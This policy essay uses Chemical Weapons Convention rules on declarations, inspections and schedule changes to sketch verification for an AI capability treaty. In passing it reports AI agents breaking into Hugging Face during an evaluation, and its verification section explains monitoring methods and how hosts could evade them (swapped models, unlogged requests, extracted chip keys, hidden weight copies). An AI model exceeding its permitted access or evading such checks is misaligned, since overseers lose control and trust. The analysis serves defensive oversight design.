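The yearly site report is the most detailed document. For each chemical, the state gives the name, structural formula and number in the Chemical Abstracts registry, a standard catalogue of substances. The state also lists any scheduled precursors used in production. This makes false reporting harder, because a site that used a large amount of precursor but declared almost no product would have to explain the difference.

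The main facility must always describe its production methods, while the other, smaller sites must do so only for protective work. Only the smaller sites must forecast when in the year they will produce.

A state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to a third country. A laboratory with some left over can use it, destroy it or, apparently, return it to the supplier. National rules can lengthen the wait for a shipment. American companies must notify BIS at least 45 days before a shipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). That leaves officials about two weeks to prepare the government's own notice.

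### How well states keep the deadlines

Most Schedule 1 producers file their forecasts on time. According to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2024), 21 of the 24 states with declared facilities met the October 2024 deadline. The result was the same in October 2025, when Finland was 11 days late, Serbia 26 and Belgium 34, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Finland and Serbia apparently missed the 2024 deadline too, since neither is on the list of states that met it. The 2025 delays did little harm, because even Belgium's forecast arrived eight weeks before the year it covered.

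The record is worse for reports on past activity, which many more states owe because they also cover ordinary chemical plants. For 2024, 76 states filed on time and another 25 filed late, including Kuwait, which was a year late. For 2025, only 72 met the deadline. Among the Schedule 1 producers, Belgium filed its 2024 report one day late and Serbia nearly four months late. Finland, which is often late with its October declaration, filed more than five weeks early.

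A state that files late pays no fine. In 2007 the Executive Council asked states that expected to miss a deadline to warn the Secretariat as early as possible, but only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had done so by the deadline for the 2025 reports. The main pressure is publicity, because the OPCW names the states that filed their forecasts on time. It usually does so within three weeks, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, dates the latest of these notes to 16 October 2026. Filing could also be easier, since only 42 of the 72 reports for 2025 came through the OPCW's secure electronic system, according to the OPCW (2026).

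Transfers are rare enough to check one by one. In their reports for 2023, 17 states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW found that both sides had declared 28 of them, and only the receiving state had declared the other. The year before, one of ten transfers was also declared only by the receiving state (OPCW (2024)). Requiring both sides to report is useful because a sender can hide a shipment only if the receiver hides it too.

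Comparing the two sides' declarations is harder for trade in the less dangerous chemicals. Of 807 Schedule 2 and 3 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to need declaring, 567 had discrepancies. The OPCW attributes such mismatches to causes such as weak national laws, confusion over units of weight, disagreement about how to declare mixtures, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. None of these is evidence of cheating, but a real diversion would be hard to notice among hundreds of honest errors. An AI treaty with thousands of licensed users would have the same problem unless software matched the two sides' records.

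### How saxitoxin got its exception

The 30-day notice almost immediately caused trouble for transfers of saxitoxin, the shellfish poison. In the late 1990s the only internationally accepted safety test for shellfish was to inject an extract into mice, and laboratories needed a little pure saxitoxin to calibrate it. More than 30 countries ran monitoring programmes. Blooms of the algae that produce the toxin were unpredictable, so a laboratory could suddenly need more saxitoxin.

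Before the Convention, a laboratory could get saxitoxin within days. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that the new rules had lengthened the wait to as much as six or eight weeks. One supplier's standard unit held 360 micrograms, and the quantities needed for monitoring were far below a lethal dose. Some researchers needed radioactively labelled saxitoxin, but countries that couldn't purify their own could no longer get any, and some work on antidotes had stopped.

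Scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notice period "puts at risk human lives" and suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams could meet urgent needs in research and health. The States Parties then changed Part VI. For transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes, both governments can now notify the OPCW as late as the moment of transfer. Five milligrams is about 14 of those standard units. States still have to notify the OPCW and include the shipment in their yearly reports. The exception is narrower than the scientists' proposal, because a shipment purely for research still needs 30 days' notice.

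Shellfish laboratories had this problem for two and a half years before it was fixed. The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the seminar met in September 1998, and the change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). Changes of this kind normally take effect 180 days after the OPCW announces their approval, so this waiting period probably accounted for about six months of the delay.

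National laws also had to change. Finland timed its new law for the same day as the treaty change, but many other countries were still working on theirs in January 2000. The United States cut its notice period for small diagnostic shipments of saxitoxin to three days. Separately, the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, let companies export without a licence certain food-testing and diagnostic kits that contained controlled toxins.

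The first version of an AI treaty should include a fast route for small, urgent uses. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait 30 days for a model that would find the vulnerability in its network, let alone two and a half years for a rule change.

### What AI developers already report

Besides the two-week notice for large training runs, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The largest companies must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

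The United States briefly had a reporting requirement closer to a chemical declaration. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers of the largest models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. BIS proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished its rule. A reporting requirement in a treaty or statute would have been harder to remove.

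None of these rules requires a developer to list the people who use a dangerous capability or to give notice before sending model weights abroad. A treaty that licensed a banned capability would need both requirements.

### A one-page declaration

The form below has one column for the forecast and one for the report. In the example, a hospital in the imaginary country of Ardenia uses a model on a foreign company's computers to search the hospital's network for flaws. The chip-hours are roughly what 20 agents would need to run for 200 hours each, under the assumptions used earlier for the hospital's request.

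| Entry | Before the year | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Name, version and fingerprint of the weights | One newer version, in use from 3 March |
| 2. Holder and host | The hospital; the host company and its data centre | No change |
| 3. Purpose | Finding flaws in the hospital's own network, under a numbered project plan | Search finished in June; 31 flaws found, 29 repaired |
| 4. Compute allowance | At most 16 H100-equivalents at once and 1,300 chip-hours in total | Highest use 16; total 1,140 |
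| 5. Users | Six people, whose names the National Authority holds | Seven; one left in April and lost access that day |
| 6. Changes | The host will move the model to another data centre in May | Move completed on 14 May |
| 7. Copies and access shared | None | None; three reports of flaws sent to software makers |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights file. Altering a single weight changes the code, so the host can't quietly swap in another model under the same name. If the host made this model by further training an older one, the form should name the older model too, much as chemists declare their precursors.

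Entry 4 includes the highest use at any moment, just as the Convention's yearly reports include the largest stock.

Entry 7 is the least reliable, since nobody can rule out an undeclared copy of the weights. It is still worth having, because a company that signs a false statement commits an offence that a prosecutor can prove as soon as an undeclared copy turns up.

### Transfers without a shipment

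In 2008 the Conference defined imports and exports, solely for Schedule 2 and 3 declarations, as the "physical movement" of chemicals across a border. Applied to AI, that definition would not count a foreign user's access to a hosted model as an export, because the weights stay where they are. Export law offers better precedents. The EU's rules on goods with military uses already treat making controlled software available electronically to someone abroad as an export, and American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export to the visitor's home country.

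| Event | Is it a transfer? | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to a partner abroad | Yes | 30 days, from both governments |
| A developer copies weights to its own data centre abroad | Yes, because another government now controls the site | 30 days, from both governments |
| A host gives a foreign organisation access | Yes | From both governments, by the time access begins |
| An approved foreign user sends another request | No | None; the yearly total includes it |
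| A user trains a new model on the answers, and it gains the banned capability | Yes, if the user shares it abroad; either way it needs its own licence | 30 days, if the user shares it abroad |
| A user tells a foreign software maker about a flaw | No | None; the yearly report mentions it |

The ban on passing a chemical to a third country would be weaker if applied to model weights, because the recipient can send a copy and keep the original. Transfers of weights should therefore be very rare. The equivalent for hosted access is a ban on reselling access and sharing logins, which OpenAI already imposes on its vetted cyber customers.

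Notices from both sides would also catch a kind of fraud that is rare in chemical transfers. Suppose a criminal poses as a hospital in Ardenia and tricks a company abroad into giving it an account. The company's government would report a new user in Ardenia, but Ardenia's National Authority would have no such hospital on its list. If both governments had to notify the treaty body within a day, the company could cut off the account before the criminal did much with it.

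### Does 180 days' notice fit AI?

If every new model needed 180 days' notice, licensed defenders would always be behind, while attackers using open-weight models would not have to wait. If notice had been given when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the 180 days would have ended in August. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 180 days' notice only for a new site or for changes to what the state originally declared about a site, such as its location or equipment. A declared laboratory can make a different Schedule 1 chemical with the same equipment simply by including it in the next forecast. An AI treaty could similarly require 180 days' notice of a new data centre for the weights, but perhaps only two weeks' notice of a new model at a data centre already declared.

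The shorter notice should come before testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers plan large training runs well in advance but often can't predict what the model will be able to do, so they could declare the planned compute at the start and the test results later. Yearly reports are too infrequent for a field that changes this quickly. Quarterly reports would be a reasonable compromise, and California already uses that interval.

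Expanding a ban to cover something people are already doing creates another difficulty. In 2019 the States Parties added several new chemicals to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. The treaty didn't say what a laboratory already working with them should do, and a strict reading could have stopped the work for 180 days. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) let work at declared sites continue if the state sent any necessary update by 2 October 2020. Sites that had not yet started still had to give the full 180 days' notice. The same rule would suit an AI capability that hospitals were already using when governments banned it.

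### Who sees the declarations

Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, a state can mark the information it sends to the OPCW as confidential. The OPCW classifies sensitive material as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If a staff member leaks information, the Director-General can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW isn't liable for the damage.

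Despite these rules, the same annex provides that States Parties routinely receive one another's yearly declarations, which lets a country check on a rival. The public sees much less. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles appears in the OPCW's reports only as "a State Party" because it asked for its name to be Highly Protected. Outside experts generally take it to be South Korea. The public can find out that Finland was 11 days late with a form, but the annual report doesn't name the state that failed to declare a shipment.

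An AI declaration would contain different kinds of secrets. The hospital's report shows that two flaws in its network remained unrepaired, which could help an attacker. A list of users would show whom to bribe. A developer that reported exactly how much computing its model needed for each word would reveal to competitors how efficient its design was. The National Authority should therefore hold the names and the details of flaws, while the treaty body receives the purpose, the number of users and the chip-hours. Other members could see each country's totals.

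Leaving names out of declarations protects hospitals but makes cheating easier, because a government could declare 200 users at hospitals when half of them worked for its intelligence service. The treaty body would need the right to ask for the names behind a sample of entries, and it would have to keep them as confidential as the OPCW keeps the name of its anonymous member.

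## Inspecting what has been declared

Inspectors who visit a declared laboratory can often catch a false description of its work by comparing its records with its stocks, but they are unlikely to learn about another laboratory that the government never declared. The OPCW's routine inspections in 2024 found mostly paperwork problems. In May 2026, however, inspectors in Syria found bombs and rockets that the country should have declared in 2013.

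### What inspectors check at a Schedule 1 site

Paragraphs 21 to 32 of Part VI, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, set out what inspectors must verify. At the main facility, they check the amounts of chemicals. At the other declared sites, they also check what the chemicals are for, whether any have been diverted, and whether anyone is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

A government must conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW for each declared site, setting out the inspection procedures. The Conference approves a model text as a starting point. States that joined with a site already running had 180 days to conclude an agreement. Settling in advance which records inspectors may read prevents disputes when they arrive, but it also lets a dishonest operator anticipate what they will probably request.

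Part VI requires monitoring by on-site instruments as well as visits. A seal on a storeroom or a sensor on a reaction vessel can show whether somebody used the room or vessel while the inspectors were away.

The treaty sets no fixed number of inspections. Their frequency and length depend on the risk that the site poses to the Convention. Inspectors consider which chemicals the main facility handles and how much each smaller site makes, along with every site's features and the kind of work done there.

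### How often inspectors come

The OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 2024. An inspector day in the table is one inspector working for one day. The last column shows how long visiting every site once would take at the 2024 rate.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector days per visit | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 21 | 2.5 |
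| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 8 | 32 |

A Schedule 1 inspection therefore takes about two and a half times as much work as an inspection of an ordinary plant, and Schedule 1 sites are inspected far more often. Inspectors can easily concentrate their effort this way because there are only 28 Schedule 1 sites. Under an AI treaty with thousands of licensed users, inspectors could not check every user this thoroughly and often, but they could check the few companies that hold the weights.

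The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in any of the 200 visits. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Mistakes in the declarations also led them to three plants that were not subject to inspection. They took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 visits. Most of the time they have to rely on records, interviews and what they can see.

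In Britain, inspectors visited Schedule 1 sites in most of the early years. Porton Down has been the only declared site since 2010, and inspectors went there that year, in 2013 and then in every odd-numbered year up to 2025, according to figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The 2025 inspection left no unresolved issues.

Nobody has suggested that Porton Down takes advantage of this pattern, but a dishonest laboratory could save its undeclared work for even-numbered years. An AI inspectorate could prevent this by choosing sites at random. If each site had a 40% chance of a visit every year, regardless of whether it was visited the year before, the number of visits would stay about the same and the operator could never count on a year without an inspection.

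### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Convention covers suspicions about undeclared sites. Any State Party can demand an inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors can arrive on as little as 12 hours' notice, but the host has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site.

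No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and a 2026 paper on AI verification still describes the right to request one as unused. No state asked for an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's other formal procedure, in that period either. Governments have preferred less confrontational routes. Ukraine, for example, invited OPCW experts after the gas attack on its front line.

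Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. Allegations of chemical attacks continued after it joined the Convention, and Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, said in a speech that the mechanism should have been invoked but "no member country was willing to do it". He doesn't explain why in that passage, but one plausible reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim that the inspection cleared it.

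The OPCW's Secretariat can't make the demand itself. When countries asked about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, the Director-General replied that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

Practical obstacles would also slow an inspection. By May 2025, 51 states had not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors may enter, and 20 had sent no usable information about visas (OPCW). The treaty requires states to provide both, but it seems that nobody has insisted because nobody expected to need the information.

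Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the right to inspect anywhere but should change who can use it. The treaty could let the inspectorate's own staff start short-notice inspections, or it could require a few each year at randomly chosen sites, so that no visit amounted to an accusation. Some governments would object to both.

An AI version also needs to remove the delay of up to 108 hours, because an operator can wipe a computer in minutes, whereas traces of nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up. The Convention lets the host log off its computer systems before inspectors come in, to protect secrets. An AI version should require the host to preserve its logs from the moment it receives notice.

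### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, so disarmament was complete as far as the declaration showed.

From 2014, inspectors raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and Syria amended it 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents. By May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the issues. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

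In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two declared sites of Syria's main weapons research centre, with full access to every room. In 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, and six years later Syria had still not explained its presence well enough for them to close the question (OPCW).

President Bashar Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations. That month they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the news to a general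 audience.

Even a cooperative government could not guarantee that evidence would survive until inspectors arrived. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but poor security delayed its visit. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from gas cylinders (OPCW).

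The work has since sped up. In June 2026 the new government declared another production facility, two storage sites and more munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, which quotes the foreign minister. Syria regained its suspended rights in the OPCW in July and destroyed 42 bombs under supervision in August. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

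The UN's disarmament chief credited the May discovery to years of work by OPCW officials, according to Guldogan (2026), in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*. That is fair, since the officials kept the file open when accepting the amended declaration would have been easier. They could tell the declaration was incomplete, but to find the weapons they needed a change of government and help from people who had worked in the programme.

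### Ways to check an AI licence

Inspectors at a licensed AI site would want to know which model the declared chips are running, whether people are using it within the licence, and whether a copy of the weights has left the site. Most published ideas for checking these things come from people who want to enforce much wider restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including whistleblowers, resident auditors, automated code reviews and sting operations. Scher, who works at MIRI and was the lead author of its 2025 draft treaty, ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits and describes some as far from ready.

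An earlier report that he cites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), groups verification methods into six layers. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblowing. The idea is that a cheat would have to get past several at once. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attempt to fool it.

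### Which model is running

An inspector could watch the host's computer calculate the fingerprint of the stored weights and compare it with the one on the declaration form. Software companies routinely use the same technique to show that a download is intact. The fingerprint identifies the stored file, but the host could store the licensed model and run a different one.

To catch this, the inspector could rerun a sample of the requests. The host would log every request and answer, and send the inspector a fingerprint of each day's log so that it couldn't rewrite the log later. The inspector would pick requests at random, run them through the declared weights on a separate computer that both sides trusted, and compare the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the log would also have to include the random numbers used. Chips round their calculations slightly differently,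 so the inspector would have to tolerate small mismatches. Researchers have prototyped this on open-weight models, but apparently no regulator has tried it on a commercial service. Rerunning logged requests also can't reveal a request that the host never logged.

The chip itself could report what it is running. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already produce a signed statement about their software, and cloud companies offer this feature to customers who don't want to have to trust them. But the host of a licensed model would have the chips in its own building. In 2025 researchers showed, in an attack they called TEE.fail, that someone with physical access and fairly cheap equipment could extract the secret keys on which such statements depend. A treaty would need chips that resist tampering by their owners, or inspectors' seals on the machines.

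Scher also considers chips that run only approved models. Such chips are only a proposal so far. The nearest precedent he finds is digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and games, which has a poor record.

### Whether use stays within the licence

The amount of use is the easiest part of a declaration to check, because chips consume electricity. The Ardenian hospital in the model declaration reported 1,140 chip-hours on sixteen H100-class chips, or about 71 hours with all sixteen running. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips should have used roughly 800 kilowatt-hours. If a sealed meter showed 2,400, the host would have to explain about 140 extra hours of work. Idle chips draw power too, so small differences would mean little. The method works only if the host sets the sixteen chips aside for the hospital, which many cloud services would find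 wasteful.

Power use and memory traffic may also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. Researchers have prototyped software that sorts computing jobs using these signals, and Scher points out that cloud companies already offer similar tools to detect secret cryptocurrency mining. Such tools might distinguish training a model from running one, but they couldn't distinguish a hospital searching its own network from a criminal searching someone else's, since the chips do the same work in both cases.

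That requires a person or program to read the requests. AI companies already run classifiers, programs that label each request as acceptable or not, and adding a forbidden subject to what they screen for would be fairly easy. Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifier checks every request. Users may also disguise what they are asking.

An inspector could instead read a random sample. That would probably have missed the six break-ins among Anthropic's test records, but it works well for common violations. If one request in a hundred broke the licence, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling would probably catch a licence holder who used a cyber model mainly for attacks. Someone who asked one question about a nerve agent in a year of honest work would probably go unnoticed unless software checked every request.

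### Whether a copy has left

Nobody can rule out a hidden copy, so the practical aim is to make copying slow or noticeable enough for someone to stop it.

A licensed user receives text, which takes up far less space than the model's weights. In the earlier example of a year's allowance, sixteen chips wrote 1,980 tokens a second, or about eight kilobytes. If the building's network let out data only at that rate, a thief would need about four years to send out a one-terabyte model, or one year if the model were compressed to a quarter of its size. A host with a thousand times as many chips would need a limit a thousand times higher, and a terabyte could leave in a day and a half. This is a good reason to keep a licensed model on a small group of chips with its own connection, even if a large data centre would be cheaper.

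Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, as a defence against theft. To rely on this limit, an outside body would have to check that network traffic had no other way out. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so guards would also have to search people at the door and inspectors would have to seal the machines.

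Slightly altering each licensed copy would help investigators trace leaks. If a copy turned up on a criminal's computer, they could tell from its alterations who had lost it. Researchers have prototyped such marks, although further training can weaken or remove them. Because the copies would differ, each would need its own declared fingerprint.

All of this starts only when the inspectors arrive, so a developer could already have made a hidden copy the week before. Syria's problems also began with its initial declaration. Inspectors should therefore ask for the history of the weights from the end of training onward, including every machine that has stored them, and keep asking when the answers are inconsistent.

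| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights file | Which model the host has stored | Demonstrated, in everyday use for software |
| Rerunning a sample of requests | Which model gave the answers | Prototyped |
| Signed statement from the chip | What software the chip is running | On sale to cloud customers, unreliable against the chip's owner |
| Chips that run only approved models | That no other model is in use | Proposed |
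| Power meters | How much work the chips did | Demonstrated as meters, proposed for AI licences |
| Software that recognises types of computing job | Training or ordinary use | Prototyped |
| Classifiers that read requests | Forbidden uses | Demonstrated inside companies, not proven complete to outsiders |
| Limit on outgoing data | That nobody could quickly send out the weights | In use at one company, proposed for inspectors |
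| Marks in each copy | Who lost a stolen copy | Prototyped |

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Scher proposes the same for AI companies, with auditors supplied by the treaty's own inspectorate. A resident auditor sees how a company works on ordinary days as well as when it has prepared for a visit. Such an auditor could have questioned the decision by OpenAI staff to let the evaluation continue after the security alert on 27 June, at the time they made it.

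In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Outside researchers had already spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Permanent placements have so far only been promised, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

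A treaty or a law would have to say who pays the evaluators, what they may see and whom they can tell without the company's permission. It would also have to address the risk that evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may stop asking awkward questions. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, which brings in fresh people, but it complains that the limit also loses it skills it needs. In 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. Moving evaluators between companies every couple of years might keep both their independence and their experience, although the companies would worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

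Some tasks may not need a resident human inspector. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and experiment logs and report only what bears on compliance, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader. Programs that search code for bugs are common, but nobody has shown that one can verify compliance with a treaty. The inspectors would have to make sure that the program was given all the code and that the developer hadn't found a way to mislead it.

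He also thinks inspectors should review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group doing forbidden research on a few hidden chips would eventually want a big cluster to train a full-sized model. If inspectors watched all the big clusters, they could recognise the secret methods when the group tried to use them. This is one of the few ways that checking a declared site could expose an undeclared one.

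### Work that nobody declares

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites research that found developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Cheating is a little easier to detect with a licensed AI capability, because a cheater needs the model's weights as well as the chips. As long as only a few companies hold a model, investigators can start with them. If the weights are public, a hidden cluster of sixteen chips would be enough to run many models, and inspecting the licensed sites would not reveal it.

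Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find more secret projects than any device. The history of chemical and biological weapons supports him. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, and former insiders told the OPCW about the cylinders near Aleppo. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that a treaty might offer asylum to informants and their families. An AI treaty could adopt such a scheme immediately because it needs no new technology.

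He also suggests international search warrants, issued by a judge whom the host country has approved. One advantage over the challenge inspection is that a judge could act on an informant's evidence without any government having to accuse another in public. But a government running the secret project itself would probably not approve the judge.

Informants may become scarcer. A secret AI project today needs skilled researchers, any of whom might report it. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of this research, after which a handful of people could run a project with little besides chips. He suggests keeping AI systems that can do such research away from unmonitored chips, but admits that company security probably wouldn't stop a determined state. A whistleblower scheme is therefore likely to be most useful in a treaty's first years, while secret projects still need large staffs.

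## Changing the list as technology moves

Inspectors at Schedule 1 sites look mainly for chemicals on the schedule, so a new poison can go undeclared until the States Parties add it. The first additions came into force more than two years after a 2018 nerve agent attack in England. A list of banned AI capabilities would need to change faster. It would also need a way to remove entries, because a capability that only one company has today may be in free software next year.

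### The two procedures in Article XV

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes the treaty's main text very hard to change. At least a third of the States Parties must support holding an Amendment Conference, one vote against defeats the proposal, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure, which also covers administrative and technical details in the other annexes:

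1. The Director-General circulates the proposal and has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that the members adopt or reject it.
3. The recommendation becomes final unless a State Party objects within 90 days.
4. After an objection, the Conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

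A single country can delay a change to the schedules but can't veto it. If the Council uses its full 90 days and nobody objects, the process takes about 360 days.

The drafters kept the rules on challenge inspections and parts of the Confidentiality Annex out of the simpler procedure, so two-thirds of the members can't rewrite them over the objections of the rest. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties update the list of capabilities through a simpler procedure, but require a full amendment to change the rights of inspectors or the protection of secrets.

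### How Novichok agents reached Schedule 1

Soviet chemists began developing Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later described the agents in a book, but the schedules still did not change.

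On 4 March 2018 somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and she later died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied involvement. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) notes that the chemical was on no schedule at the time of the poisonings.

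Using a Novichok agent was already illegal before the listing, since the general purpose criterion doesn't depend on the schedules. Its absence from the schedules affected reporting and limits, so a defence laboratory could make the agent without counting it toward the one-tonne cap.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
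| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the three countries' proposal by consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council fails to agree on Russia's proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia objects to the January recommendation |
| September 2019 | Russia drops the most disputed of its five additions |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
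| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect |

Canada's foreign ministry was "very alarmed by this Russian obstruction", Sanders-Zakre of the Arms Control Association reported in 2019. But Russia's objection could only send the matter to the Conference. Russia then offered to merge the two proposals, and the other three countries refused. Russia dropped its fifth addition, which the Secretariat had found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the consultations between the two sides that preceded the modified proposal. The lack of a veto probably helped, since Russia could gain more by getting some of its proposed chemicals listed than by holding out.

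The first proposal took 600 days to come into force. Without Russia's objection, it could have taken about 360 days and come into force in October 2019. That would still have been 19 months after the Salisbury attack, because the sponsors had spent seven months preparing the proposal.

The States Parties listed most of the new chemicals as families, so a chemist can't escape the rules with a small change to a molecule. But one of the entries taken from Russia's proposal names only a single chemical, and Costanzi and Koblentz urged the parties to add its relatives. In August 2020, two months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent that the new entries did not cover. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kelle stresses the limits of using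 lists to apply a general ban. He recommends that states reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

### What changed for laboratories with small samples

The OPCW let laboratories that were already working with the new chemicals continue. If a site had never been declared, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020 to continue the work in 2021. It then had to conclude a facility agreement and accept a first inspection as soon as possible. The first report on past activity covered only the period since 7 June and was due on 31 March 2021. If inspectors visited a declared site before then and saw work with the new chemicals, they recorded it for future reference, with no legal consequences at that stage.

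Many small users had less to do. The usual exemption for small civilian laboratories covered the new chemicals, and a laboratory that only kept a vial to calibrate its instruments had no production site to declare. The vial still counted toward the country's one-tonne limit from the first day, and sending it abroad required notice from both governments.

The new duties applied only to current and future work. A government that had already dismantled a site did not have to declare it. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichok agents were first developed. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. An AI developer could exploit a similar rule much more easily by deleting a model and its records just before a listing took effect. The duty to keep records should therefore begin as soon as somebody proposes a listing.

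### AI-assisted chemistry

The 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model showed how quickly software could outpace a list of named chemicals. Jogalekar (2025) argues in *The Sarin shortcut* that the Convention's "static lists" can't keep up, citing the 27 months between the first known use of a Novichok agent and its listing. He wants regulators to judge chemicals by their effects on the body as well as their structure, and to use AI to predict new threats.

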